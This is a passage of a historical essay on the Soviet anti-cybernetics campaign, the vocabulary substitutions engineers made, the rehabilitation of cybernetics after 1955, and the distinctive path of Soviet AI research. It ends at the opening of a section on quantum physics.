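Rapoport and the other geneticists lost their laboratories as well as their vocabulary, but Soviet computer engineers kept their laboratories. Between 1950 and 1954, the press denounced the ideas most closely associated with computers while the government spent heavily on the machines. The engineers' case therefore comes closer to showing how restrictions on vocabulary affect research when laboratories stay open.

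### One set of terms for animals and machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics* in 1948. He described its subject as control and communication in animals and machines, and thought the same few ideas applied to both.

One idea the campaign removed was feedback. A person reaching for a cup watches the gap between hand and cup and corrects the movement until the gap closes. A servomechanism, such as the motor that turns a gun towards a target, measures the gap electrically and corrects itself in much the same way. Wiener and his followers believed that this kind of feedback, which works against the error, also regulates bodies and societies.

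Another was information. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, had shown how to measure the information in a message and how much a noisy channel can carry. His mathematics does not depend on what the channel is made of, and cyberneticians applied it to nerves as well as telephone lines. They also compared the brain with the new electronic computers, since a nerve cell either fires or does not, as an element in a computer is either on or off. They likened human memory to computer storage, and thinking to computation.

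Soviet philosophers drew their objections to cybernetics from official doctrine, which held that living things and societies obey their own laws, and that these do not reduce to the laws of simpler matter. Critics called cybernetics "mechanistic" because it explained thought as signalling between switches. They also called it "idealistic", because Wiener had remarked that "information is information, not matter or energy", which was hard to fit into a philosophy that put matter first. They applied the same label to the way cyberneticians put formulae in place of reality.

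The charges of mechanicism and idealism were hard to reconcile, since a mechanist was supposed to see little besides matter and an idealist to neglect it. In 1953 a contributor to the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, writing as "Materialist", combined them by declaring that cybernetics was mechanicism turning into idealism. At a discussion in Moscow the following year, the electrical engineer Viktor Taft chose the charge of mechanicism. Lenin had accused physicists of idealism for losing sight of matter behind their equations. Taft said Wiener did the opposite and treated his equations as if they were physical things.

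### A campaign against an unread book

In January 1950 *Time* put a computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American material to fill, and in May Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, used the story to mock the American fascination with "thinking machines". Capitalists, he wrote, had a "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers and soldiers with obedient robots. He also ridiculed businessmen who wanted computers to process economic information.

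Agapov's article shows that all he knew about cybernetics came from that issue of Time, possibly in large part from its cover, according to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). Other writers took the article as a signal from above. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who had not read Wiener either, drew most of his arguments from Agapov and published two attacks of his own. Wiener meant his warning that computers were "bound to devalue the human brain" as a criticism of a society run on buying and selling. Iaroshevskii read it as contempt for humanity, and added that people with such ideas concluded that most of the human race must be exterminated.

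Soviet libraries had withdrawn *Cybernetics* after Agapov's article, so critics would have had difficulty checking quotations. Each critic repeated the previous one's accusations and added a few. They denounced Wiener's theory as a weapon of American aggression, ignoring or unaware that he had refused to take part in military research after Hiroshima. In 1954 a standard philosophical dictionary still defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudo-science".

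The campaign had no equivalent of the August 1948 session on biology, and nobody seems to have closed a computing laboratory or dismissed an engineer because of it. Popular accounts tend to overstate the danger. Kurek writes in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* that research on high-speed computers suddenly became "a treasonous endeavor". But in January 1950, four months before Agapov wrote, the government had ordered two competing projects to build large computers, and it supported both throughout the campaign. The critics also praised the machines. One called the computer a real scientific achievement, and "Materialist" thought it valuable for many branches of the economy. Agapov looked forward to machines that would free people from the "dirty" mental labour of long calculations.

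### "Overtake and surpass", "criticize and destroy"

Gerovitch describes Soviet scientists as caught between two slogans. The first came from Stalin, who told them in 1946 to overtake and surpass foreign science. Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who ran Moscow's Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology, warned its staff in September 1950 that they were ten to fifteen years behind the Americans and had five years to catch up. The second slogan, "criticize and destroy", targeted the ideology that Western science supposedly carried. In December 1952 a leader of the Party organisation at Lavrent'ev's institute announced that idealism in the physical and mathematical sciences "must be weeded out".

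The two demands conflicted whenever an engineer opened an American journal. He had to borrow from foreign work to catch up, but colleagues could then accuse him of "kowtowing" to the West. If he ignored it, they could accuse him of deliberately holding back Soviet science. He had no general rule for predicting which slogan would apply on a given day.

Scientists escaped ideological attack through what Gerovitch calls de-ideologization, separating a theory's technical core, which they kept, from its philosophical interpretation, which they left to the critics. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov set out the principle in a popular science magazine in 1951 and 1952. He argued that the content of a mathematical theory does not depend on the social system in which it was discovered, and that only its interpretation reflects a society's ideology. He could therefore condemn the idealism of Western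 logicians while recommending that Soviet mathematicians develop those logicians' formal logic further. Physicists defended quantum mechanics in the same way.

The scientists' critics had already drawn much the same split that Gerovitch presents as the scientists' device. Dmitri Pospelov, a computer scientist who attended some of the later debates, describes the attacks in Pospelov and Fet's *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia* (1998). A 1950 article against mathematical logic claimed to reject only a reactionary tendency, not the subject itself. "Materialist" did the same with computers in 1953, approving of fast calculation but condemning any attempt to draw conclusions about nature or society from how the machines worked. The engineers could therefore keep using computers for calculation, which nobody had attacked, and give up drawing such conclusions.

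### How engineers divided the subject

Leading Soviet computer scientists defined the computer as a calculating machine and rejected comparisons with the brain. Sergei Lebedev, whose group was building a computer near Kiev, told a closed scientific council in January 1951 that it worked on the principle of an adding machine. The next year he and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh wrote a secret report on the state of Soviet computing. They noted that the bourgeois press often compared computers with the human brain, and they dismissed such claims as "totally absurd". They also counted three large digital computers under construction in the Soviet Union, against eleven running in the United States and ten more being built there, and asked for urgent measures to close the gap. Dismissing the brain comparison let them cite American progress without seeming to admire American philosophy.

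Foreign books needed more work because their publishers were held responsible for them. In 1954, an editor at the Foreign Literature Publishing House said that prefaces and comments must protect the Soviet reader from alien ideology. Dmitrii Panov, who edited the 1952 translation of an American handbook, *High-Speed Computing Devices*, told readers that he had removed dubious analogies between people and machines in the style of the "cyberneticians".

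Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" received the most thorough treatment. It appeared in Russian in 1953 as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". Its editor, Nikolai Zheleznov, wrote in the preface that Wiener and others had stretched the theory's terms to cover biology and psychology, as when they spoke of the "channel capacity" of the human brain. He called them "philosophizing ignoramuses" and complained that their exercises "cast a shadow" on a theory of great scientific and practical importance. Zheleznov thus used the campaign's vocabulary to get Shannon's work published.

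His new title removed the generality of Shannon's theory, which the preface did not mention. The theory concerns communication of any kind, and electricity is only one way of sending a signal. A Russian engineer could learn the mathematics from the translation, but a linguist or physiologist who saw the title in a catalogue would have had little reason to open it.

The method worked well for getting technical knowledge past the censor. Gerovitch finds that most Western publications on computing appeared in Russian within two years. A survey of programmable computers published in Basel in 1951 came out within a year in a Russian journal of rocket technology and became a basic text for the first programming course at Moscow University. Shannon's 1948 paper took about five years to appear in Russian. Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten, and the 1958 Russian edition still lacked the passages that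 readers might have taken as criticism of the Soviet system.

These intervals measure the campaign's effect better than the word lists do. A book of circuits and methods appeared quickly with a few paragraphs missing. A book that mostly compared organisms with machines would have had little left to publish after an editor removed the comparisons.

### Which words changed, and how completely

In print, Soviet computer specialists usually replaced "information" with "data", "memory" with "storage" and "servomechanism" with "tracking device". "Information theory" became the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise. The original words were part of Wiener's shared vocabulary for people and machines, but the substitutes applied only to equipment.

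In private the change was less complete. Malinovsky, an engineer who knew Lebedev, prints the secret minutes of the January 1951 council in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. In them I. T. Shvets, who chaired the meeting, advises dropping the term "logical operations", saying "because the machine cannot make logic operations". Gerovitch instead connects the advice with the philosophers' claim to logic. Shvets listed the term as the third of three shortcomings, after complaints that Lebedev had not claimed priority for the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences and had not worked closely enough with other institutes. He may have been passing on a political warning in technical language, as people often did, or he may have believed what he said, since plenty of engineers thought that a machine following instructions was not reasoning.

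Whatever his motive, the operations stayed in the machine. The minutes record Lebedev telling the council that the machine could add, subtract, multiply, divide, compare, shift and halt. Comparison, which lets a program choose its next step based on an earlier result, is the kind of operation that the disputed term described, but Lebedev could name it without using the term.

"Memory" did not vanish either. In the Russian text of the minutes, which Malinovsky published in a 1992 article, Lebedev calls the parts that hold numbers *elementy zapominaniia*, "elements for remembering". In a note to the Academy of Sciences, he wrote of the machine's *zapominaiushchee ustroistvo*, or "remembering device". Both phrases use an ordinary Russian word for human remembering. As late as 1954, Eduard Meerovich, who explained the merits of "storage" and "depot", still described the change as something engineers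 might do. The substitution was probably more a habit of editors and cautious authors than a rule everybody followed.

All this is good evidence that the wording changed, but there is little sign that the engineers lost a concept. They chose the substitute terms because they understood the comparison and wanted to avoid it. Gerovitch notes that computer specialists outwardly endorsed the campaign in their political education sessions, then went back to designing military control systems on cybernetic principles.

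### Did the calculator crowd out other computers?

Gerovitch argues that by presenting the computer as a giant calculator, Soviet specialists limited its uses to mathematical physics and eliminated the prospect of biological and sociological modelling. They also played down its value for processing economic data. If he is right, wording that they first adopted for protection ended up limiting their research.

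The work of Lebedev's machine, the MESM (its Russian initials), fits the description. Its first real task, in December 1951, was a table of probabilities for judging artillery accuracy. The machine computed 585 values in two and a half hours, using about 250,000 operations. Later it tested whether a planned power line from Kuibyshev on the Volga to Moscow would remain stable. That job was civilian, but it still meant solving equations that engineers had already written down. However, Lebedev had spent most of his career on power networks and had wanted a computer to solve such problems, so the choice of tasks does not prove that he was avoiding others.

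Better evidence comes from the Energy Institute in Moscow, where the engineer Isaak Bruk ran a laboratory that had built a small computer, the M-1. One of the few English copies of *Cybernetics* in the country circulated there, and several of Bruk's staff read it. In 1954 the institute discussed a lecture by the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov on using computers for logical purposes. Mikhail Kartsev, who had worked on the M-1, told the meeting that he and his colleagues were less interested in military applications than in "their wider applications". Nikolai Matiukhin, who had led the M-1's construction, proposed using computers in economics. American businesses already used them, he said, and a socialist society had all the more reason to mechanise its planning.

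The example of Kartsev and Matiukhin supports Gerovitch's argument, because people who encountered the wider idea of a computer quickly thought of wider uses for it. It also shows the argument's limits, because two young engineers could propose such uses in an open discussion when the campaign was only beginning to fade. Matiukhin needed no special vocabulary to make his proposal. He took an American example and argued for it on socialist grounds.

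Others at the discussion were more restrictive, as the transcript printed by Pospelov and Fet shows. Liapunov had no objection to the technical side of cybernetics. He was more careful about biology, where he thought the comparison with reflexes and the nervous system deserved study and contained nothing idealistic. He rejected the application to society outright. He said it was obscurantism to treat people as elements that answer only yes or no, though he blamed bad sociology for this and not cybernetics. In his lecture he had also addressed the worry about thinking machines. He argued that when a computer controls the lifts in a tall building or proves a theorem in geometry, the creative work belongs to the person who wrote the program. He could therefore recommend such uses without claiming that the machine could think.

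Vadim Gorushkin, a specialist in power systems, thought computers were mainly for calculation and accepted logical uses only as secondary. He doubted that a vacuum tube could represent the varied properties of a living cell. But he had a broad view of calculation. He wanted researchers to run every combination of conditions instead of testing two or three versions of a design, and he suggested that a computer might automatically distribute the load across a power network.

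Taft went furthest towards the official position. He wanted to keep automatic control, the mathematics of signals and some branches of mathematical logic, but drop the word "cybernetics" and the generalisations it stood for. Unlike Agapov, he had read Wiener. He made the practical argument that inventors had long failed to make a sewing machine because they tried to copy the movements of the human hand, and succeeded only when they stopped. A sceptical engineer in another country might have said the same about copying the brain. But on economics Taft quoted Stalin, who had written that most laws of political economy last only for a certain historical period. Taft concluded that researchers could not apply statistics to society as freely as to nature.

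The transcript cannot show how much of this was conviction. Liapunov later led the effort to spread cybernetics across the Soviet sciences, so his severe stance on society may have been partly tactical. The clearest sign of ideology closing off a use of computers is that Taft invoked Stalin a year after Stalin's death, although even Taft did not object to mathematical methods for particular questions in biology or economics.

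Gerovitch's claim is harder to establish for biology. His article mentions no biological project that anyone abandoned or refused because of the vocabulary used in computing. The biologists most likely to propose one were geneticists, who had lost their posts in 1948, and physiologists, who had been under pressure since 1950 to keep to Pavlov's account of the brain. Even if computer engineers had spoken freely of memory and information, few biologists would have been in a position to propose such projects.

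### Machine time, priority and secrecy

Computers were also scarce, and the armed forces had priority in using them. Three defence programmes, for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-missile defence, could draw money and materials from any part of the economy, and all three needed enormous amounts of calculation. Soviet computing grew only because the army was interested in it. Lebedev's first machine was built by 12 designers and 15 technicians, and Bruk's was close to a private hobby. Once officials accepted that digital computers mattered for defence, the money came quickly. Lavrent'ev's whole institute had 60 people when it was founded in 1948, and Lebedev's laboratory there had nearly 150 by April 1952.

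The customers who paid for this growth used the computers it produced. Mathematicians from the nuclear and missile programmes travelled to Kiev to use the MESM, and between November 1952 and July 1953 they ran three large programs on it that took almost 50 million operations. The same group received the first copy of the Strela, a large computer built by the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. Nuclear weapons designers were the first to use Bruk's M-1.

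In February 1955 the government created a Computation Centre at the Academy of Sciences, the only ostensibly civilian one of the decade, and gave it two large machines. A commission of leading defence researchers allotted the time. It recommended that at least a fifth go to unclassified science, but this hardly happened. Even the defence researchers fought over the hours. Keldysh, whose own institute did calculations for bombs and missiles, protested in December 1955 that 140 hours for the month were "clearly insufficient" and asked for at least 50 a week. The lists of problems reportedly went to the head of the government every week for approval. Georgii Grechko, later a cosmonaut, worked on one of the machines in those years. He remembered that nuclear researchers had it by day and rocket designers by night, and that the rest of Soviet science got what was left, "maybe five minutes for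 the Institute of Theoretical Astronomy".

*Problems of Philosophy* had published a defence of cybernetics in August 1955, so by December there was little risk in speaking of a computer's memory. The astronomers still got their five minutes. In 1952, three large machines were under construction and none was finished, so a Soviet economist could not have modelled the national plan on a computer, whatever vocabulary was allowed.

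Secrecy kept outsiders from learning enough about computers to ask questions. Fedor Maiorov, who taught computing at an engineering institute in Moscow, submitted a textbook on electronic computers in 1949. It used only published Soviet and foreign sources, left out every detail of Soviet equipment, and contained none of the condemned philosophy, but the censorship office refused to pass it. After two years he appealed to the Central Committee, which accepted the ministry's view that the book could appear only as a classified publication of the military press. Students without clearance therefore had no Soviet textbook on the subject.

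Some of this secrecy came from rivalry. The ministry and the Academy of Sciences were racing to build the first large computer, and each had reason to hide its progress from the other. In 1951 Lavrent'ev complained to the Central Committee that a newspaper article made Soviet computing look ten years out of date. The minister complained that the same article revealed too much, and the authorities sided with him. In a classified report in December 1954, Panov, the editor who had cut the analogies from the American handbook, urged the Party to admit that the machines existed. He argued that denying it was almost like claiming that the country had no railways. Soviet scientists first announced their computers in October 1955, at a conference in West Germany, and the Soviet press reported them only later.

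American computers also began as military projects, and American researchers also worked under secrecy rules. But American manufacturers sold the machines to businesses, which soon used them for payrolls and accounts, not just mathematics. The Soviet Union had no commercial computer industry, as Anne Fitzpatrick points out in her foreword to Malinovsky's book, and the defence sector had a near-monopoly on access. This difference would have limited Soviet computers to calculation for some years even without Agapov's response to Time.

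The campaign mainly determined who could learn about the wider idea of cybernetics. Researchers with clearance read Wiener in the closed sections of military libraries. Biologists and economists without clearance had newspaper accounts, which described cybernetics as a plan to replace workers with robots, and perhaps a technical translation from which an editor had removed the parts most likely to interest them. Some of them probably went without the concept for several years. Engineers missed very little, and the limits on what they could do with what they learned had other causes. In 1957, two years after the official journal had accepted cybernetics, Matiukhin joined the design of a computer network for air defence, and Kartsev took charge of building a computer for radar systems and spent the rest of his career on military machines.

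## Did Soviet research on artificial intelligence take a different path because of the ban?

Anatolii Kitov, an army engineer, was one of the readers with clearance. In 1951 or 1952 he found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of the design bureau that was building the Strela computer, and decided that cybernetics, condemned as a pseudo-science, was a serious science. He and his allies then made it respectable, and by the 1970s the Academy of Sciences had a research programme in artificial intelligence (AI). Its leaders denied that a computer could think and wanted computers to help run ports and cities, whereas the best-known American AI programs of the time imitated one person's reasoning. The ban does not clearly explain this difference, because many of those who denied that machines could think had supported cybernetics.

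### How cybernetics became respectable

Kitov took the book's ideas to Aleksei Liapunov, his former teacher, who suggested that they write an article. They recruited Sergei Sobolev, deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, whose work on the bomb made him hard to attack. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, recounts that in 1952 Kitov and Liapunov approached the editors of *Problems of Philosophy*, who agreed to publish if the Party gave permission. Central Committee officials told them that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, though not overnight, and that they should lecture on it first. If the date is right, some Party officials were ready to give way while Stalin was alive, a year before "Materialist" attacked cybernetics in the same journal.

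Kitov and Liapunov spent 1953 and 1954 lecturing at research institutes. They thanked several people for comments, including Sof'ia Ianovskaia, the logician who had once confessed to "idealistic confusion". "The Main Features of Cybernetics" appeared in August 1955, and Flores (2022) published it in English in *Soviet Cybernetics*. The paper divided the subject into the theory of information, the theory of fast electronic computers, and the theory of automatic control. It compared information with energy, an idea that had let physicists describe all of nature in one way and discard false theories such as perpetual motion. It defined control as the use of a little energy carrying information to direct a lot of energy, as when a telephone call stops a factory.

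They chose their words for safety as well as clarity. Wiener's "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback", and cybernetic models of human thinking became a theory of "self-organizing logical processes". But they still called these processes similar to human thought, the comparison that had caused the trouble. They added that they were comparing brains and machines only functionally, by what each does. They quoted Wiener only once, choosing his remark that information is neither matter nor energy, which critics had used to accuse him of idealism. They included his next sentence, which says that a materialism unable to accept this cannot survive. They also turned the campaign's suspicions on the critics, suggesting that enemies abroad might have spread the reactionary reading of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists.

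The same issue carried a defence of cybernetics by Ernest Kolman, a philosopher who had supported Lysenko and had a long record of denouncing mathematicians. In a lecture the year before, Kolman had argued that capitalists would hardly pay for institutes and congresses just to discredit Pavlov when they could buy cheaper propaganda. He took American enthusiasm for cybernetics, which Agapov and his imitators had held against it, as evidence that it worked.

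In 1959 the Academy of Sciences founded a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer. It began with eight sections, including economics, biology, linguistics and a military section, and by 1967 it had added chemistry, psychology, transport and justice. Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how fields out of favour under Stalin joined the council under new names. Structural linguistics, which studies a language as a system of related elements, became "cybernetic linguistics". Physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov's official heirs practised "physiological cybernetics", and mathematical economists practised "economic cybernetics".

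Much of this was relabelling, but in psychology the council also changed research. Soviet psychologists had worked mainly on teaching methods. *Rules of creative thinking* (Babintseva, 2023) shows that the council's psychology section, opened in 1962, supported them in measuring and modelling how people solve problems. The Academy opened its own institute of psychology ten years later.

### Genes as hereditary information

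Geneticists called their subject "biological cybernetics" and genes "units of hereditary information". In these terms, parents pass their offspring a message that directs growth, much as a small signal directs a large machine. Lysenko had declared chance the enemy of science, but chance is central to information theory, which is a branch of statistics. Geneticists could describe a mutation as an error in copying the message. To object, Lysenko's supporters now had to attack the vocabulary of computers and missile guidance, which the Party had approved.

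Kitov, Liapunov and Sobolev had presented their paper to the biology department of Moscow University, which Prezent had taken over in 1948. Gerovitch describes the cyberneticians and geneticists as allies. The geneticists needed protection, and the cyberneticians needed to show that their ideas applied to living things.

"Hereditary information" was partly a disguise, but it was also a term that biologists abroad had adopted for their own reasons. James Watson and Francis Crick had written in 1953 of the "genetical information" carried by DNA. But the permitted vocabulary reopened the subject mainly to people who already knew it. Lysenko kept Khrushchev's support until 1964, and the new words did not give geneticists control of the agricultural colleges or their textbooks.

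### From cyberspeak to CyberNewspeak

Gerovitch uses "cyberspeak" to mean the language of information, feedback and control that cyberneticians applied equally to machines, organisms and societies. Soviet scientists liked it because it sounded exact and neutral after years in which terms such as "formalism" implied a political judgment. Enthusiasts hoped to translate every science into computer models to free it from the vague, loaded language of official philosophy.

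The Party then adopted the language of cybernetics. In October 1961 its new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would build communism. Berg's council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in time for that month's Party congress, and newspapers began calling computers "machines of communism". A conference of about a thousand specialists in 1962 defined cybernetics as the science of "purposeful control of complex dynamic systems", which could cover a thermostat, a brain or a ministry. The Russian word for control, *upravlenie*, also means management and government, so officials could call for the "scientific management of society" in the same terms engineers used for machines.

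Gerovitch calls the result CyberNewspeak. Like "formalism" before it, "cybernetics" became loose enough to fit almost anything, but it was a term of approval. Researchers could work in geological or agricultural cybernetics. The information theorist Igor Poletaev complained in 1964 that "terminological inaccuracy" was turning Wiener's subject into a science of all sciences. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovskii joked about it in his letters to Liapunov, using "cybernetics" to mean a mess and calling a letter he had put in the wrong envelope "a complete cybernetics".

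Official approval of the vocabulary of cybernetics did not bring approval of its projects. In 1959 Kitov wrote to Khrushchev proposing a network of computer centres that would manage the economy in peacetime and switch to military work in war. He began a second, longer proposal by criticising the Ministry of Defence, and the Party leaders sent it to that ministry for review. Kitov lost his Party membership and his command of the ministry's computing centre. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in 1963 to plan a computerised system for the whole economy, received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Gerovitch concludes that the Soviet Union endorsed cybernetics in words while stalling the practical work, largely because officials saw computerised planning as a threat to their own power.

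### Why Soviet scientists denied that machines think

Soviet scientists could praise cybernetics after 1955 and still reject the idea of a thinking machine. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, finds two arguments repeated in many Soviet writings. One was that creative work differs in kind from calculation, so a computer can only reproduce patterns that people have given it. The other was that human thought is social, because people think with languages, tools and habits that earlier generations made, and children acquire these by taking part in activities with others. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky had developed this account of childhood before his death in 1934, and it dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s. On this view, a program that copied the workings of one brain would leave out the source of human thought, so a computer could help people think but could not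 think itself.

People with very different relations to official doctrine held this view. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, an unorthodox Marxist, argued in 1966 that Western cyberneticians had misunderstood the problem of man and machine, which was about relations between people who use machines. Iurii Lotman, who studied literature and culture as systems of signs, readily used the cybernetic vocabulary, but he wrote in 1977 that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, the consciousness people share, rather than from the individual mind. Berg, one of the leading promoters of cybernetics, expected automation to give people harder problems and leave them in final control.

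The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov came closest to dissent. In a 1961 lecture he argued that scientists could in principle model the mind, and that a machine could be intelligent without being made of the same material as a brain. But he thought that people who believed existing computers could write poetry had an overly simple idea of creativity. On whether machines can think, he wrote, "In practice, I am a big sceptic." He also criticized philosophers who wanted to settle the question by doctrine, saying it was wrong to hide behind the fact that a machine contains no dialectic.

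### Dneprov's stadium and Searle's room

In the same year the engineer and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov published "The Game", a short story that turns the Soviet position into a thought experiment. About 1,400 people at a congress of young mathematicians play a game in a stadium, each standing in an assigned place and passing on a 0 or a 1 according to fixed rules. After a few hours the organiser tells them that together they have translated a short phrase from Portuguese into Russian, which none of them had realised. He concludes that if thinking people can do this without understanding it, nobody should credit the parts of a computer with thought. Dneprov writes that even the subtlest imitation of thinking "is not thinking itself".

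The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument in 1980. In his Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other symbols. People outside pass in questions and receive answers that could have come from a native speaker. Because the man still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

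The main difference is that Searle has one man carry out the whole program, while Dneprov divides it among 1,400. This makes Dneprov's version easier to attack, because the ignorance of each player does not show that the stadium as a whole understands nothing. A single nerve cell does not understand Portuguese either, yet some brains do. Kolmogorov made the general point in his lecture, saying that a system of very many purely "arithmetical" elements can acquire "qualitatively new properties". Critics raised the same objection to Searle, and he replied that the man could memorise the rules, run the program in his head and still not understand Chinese. Dneprov's players could not give that reply, because none of them knows more than a tiny part of the procedure.

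The two men also disagreed about what the machine lacks. Searle thought understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, as digestion depends on the stomach. Dneprov called thinking the highest form of the movement of living matter, a phrase from dialectical materialism. But the argument needs no Marxist premise, and Searle reached it in California, where nobody had forbidden comparing minds and computers.

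### Managing a port

Two unrelated men named Pospelov largely created the Soviet AI programme that followed from these views. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general and specialist in automatic control, built its institutions. In 1973 he became head of the first Academy council with "artificial intelligence" in its name, and a year later he took charge of an AI section within the Council on Cybernetics. Dmitri Pospelov, a mathematician and computer scientist, developed the programme's leading theory.

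Dmitri Pospelov developed his theory partly in opposition to the American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Their General Problem Solver searched for a route from a starting position to a goal, choosing each step from moves the programmer had specified in advance. Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin called this the "maze model". Pushkin had experimented on human problem-solving and concluded that an earlier program by Newell and Simon, which proved theorems in logic, did not capture how people find new solutions. The two men argued that people in real life are not given a finished maze. In a 1972 book they proposed a machine that would build a model of its surroundings in memory and then construct the maze itself. They called it a *giromat*, after a machine in a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

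Since the mid-1960s Pospelov had also been developing what he called situational management, a way of controlling organisations too complex for ordinary mathematical planning, such as a seaport, a city or a large corporation. An engineer can design an automatic pilot because an aircraft follows known equations and has a clear purpose. A port is harder to control because no two are alike, its purpose cannot be reduced to one quantity to maximise, and it includes people who make their own decisions.

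Pospelov therefore wanted the computer to work with descriptions closer to those a manager would use. His "semiotic models" recorded quantities as well as the roles people play and the usual course of events. He also devised "pseudo-physical logics" for reasoning about space, time and causes in everyday terms, such as "quite far" or "neither far nor close" for the distance between two objects. For typical characters and plots he drew on Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian fairy tales. Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers, who keep trains moving when the timetable fails, gave him a model of how people handle such problems.

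Another source was the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied how simple automata (abstract machines that follow rules) could learn to act together by responding to local conditions, without a central controller. Pospelov later co-wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. Kirtchik points out that this view of control could be subversive in a state that planned its economy from Moscow. Soviet AI therefore did not simply carry out official doctrine.

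Germogen Pospelov campaigned for AI research while rejecting the term's literal meaning. In 1986 he told fellow Academy members that artificial intelligence "in the literal sense of the word does not exist" and never would, and in the same report asked them to set up a full council for it. The Academy agreed, and the council began work in 1987. By "AI" he meant computers that produce results like those of human creative work because people have put their knowledge into them. He had written the year before that the real contestants in a computer chess tournament were the programmers. He needed the label to win money and staff, and to compare Soviet work with that of the United States, where he thought the field employed thousands, compared with 250 people in the Soviet Union.

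### What explains the difference?

Gerovitch and Kirtchik give different answers, and neither makes the ban the main cause. *Artificial Intelligence With a National Face* (Gerovitch, 2011) traces the difference between American and Soviet research to national metaphors. Americans associated freedom with choice, and their programs chose among options. Russian culture, in his account, placed little value on freedom of choice and prized creativity, so Soviet researchers looked for the process that creates the options. According to a summary of his work on the website *history of cybernetics*, researchers in both countries believed they were discovering universal laws of thought but were generalising from the habits of their own societies.

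Kirtchik considers this misleading. She argues that Soviet writers contrasted creativity with mechanical activity and did not particularly object to choice. She attributes the Soviet approach to official and unofficial Marxist philosophy, the social psychology of the 1920s and 1930s, and the faults of the planned economy, which made coordinating large organisations an urgent problem. The Pospelovs also had to show that AI differed from systems analysis and economic cybernetics, which were rival approaches to improving Soviet management.

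Her explanation fits the details of situational management better, since a failing planning system might lead researchers to study ports and railway dispatchers, but a general Russian regard for creativity would not. Babintseva also notes that American psychologists of the time defined creative thinking much as Soviet ones did, as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is a difficulty for Gerovitch. But the needs of planning cannot explain everything either, since Simon began his career studying how officials in organisations make decisions, yet went on to write programs that imitated a single reasoner.

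The roots of the Soviet approach may go back further. Tatarchenko, Yermakova and De Mol (2021), in *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible*, connect the Soviet view of algorithms as aids to human reasoning with debates among Russian logicians before the Revolution. They also argue that the change around 1955 involved more than removing comparisons between people and machines, because logicians and programmers were developing a new idea of what a program could be.

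Many Soviet scientists compared the brain with a machine in the years after 1954, so the ban had not put them off the idea permanently. The 1955 article made the comparison in the country's leading philosophical journal. Gerovitch's *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology* (2003) shows that physiologists in the 1950s and 1960s openly compared the brain with a computer and the body with a servomechanism. At the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Mark Aizerman's group took up the perceptron, an American machine loosely modelled on nerve cells that learned to recognise patterns. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked at the same institute on the statistical theory of learning that later made them famous.

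The Academy's councils did not count any of this as AI and classed it under "bionics" or "adaptive systems". They also excluded Kaissa, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1974, because it searched through combinations of moves and did not copy the way people play. Soviet AI looks so distinctive partly because Germogen Pospelov and his colleagues decided what counted as AI. If the pattern-recognition groups are included, Soviet research looks much more like American research.

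The ban may still have affected how Soviet researchers talked about computers. In 1954 Liapunov reassured his audience that when a computer proves a theorem, the programmer does the creative work. Germogen Pospelov said nearly the same of chess in 1985. This claim helped protect researchers in 1954, and it could have become a habit, then a conviction among students who did not know why their teachers had adopted it. But the English mathematician Ada Lovelace had already written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate nothing, so the similarity between Liapunov's and Pospelov's statements is weak evidence for the ban's influence.

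A shortage of computers, rather than philosophy, also explains why Soviet research was more theoretical than Western research. Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist who attended an international congress on automatic control in Moscow in 1960, noted that Soviet papers leaned towards theory while Western ones mixed theory with application. At an international AI conference in Tbilisi in 1975, a Soviet participant complained that the American papers were utilitarian and lacked theoretical justification, but called them "effective". Researchers with little computer time can still work on theory. Germogen Pospelov linked the weakness of Soviet AI to the country's lag in computers and software, which kept growing for decades after newspapers had stopped attacking thinking machines.

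## Why did other sciences under ideological pressure fare differently from biology?

Soviet critics also accused quantum physicists, cosmologists, chemists and economists of the same faults they had found in genetics and cybernetics. The consequences ranged from a few humiliating speeches to the near-disappearance of a discipline. Because one state applied the same labels to all these fields, comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of vocabulary control. The comparison is rough because the fields also differed in how useful they were to the army, how many people worked in them and who ran them.

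### Physics and the conference that never met

Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result a physicist might get when measuring an electron. The more exactly the electron's position is fixed, the less exact its momentum can be. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr called such properties complementary. An experiment that reveals one rules out the experiment that reveals the other, and physicists need both descriptions although they cannot combine them into one picture. To Soviet materialists, this sounded as if the electron had no properties until somebody measured it.

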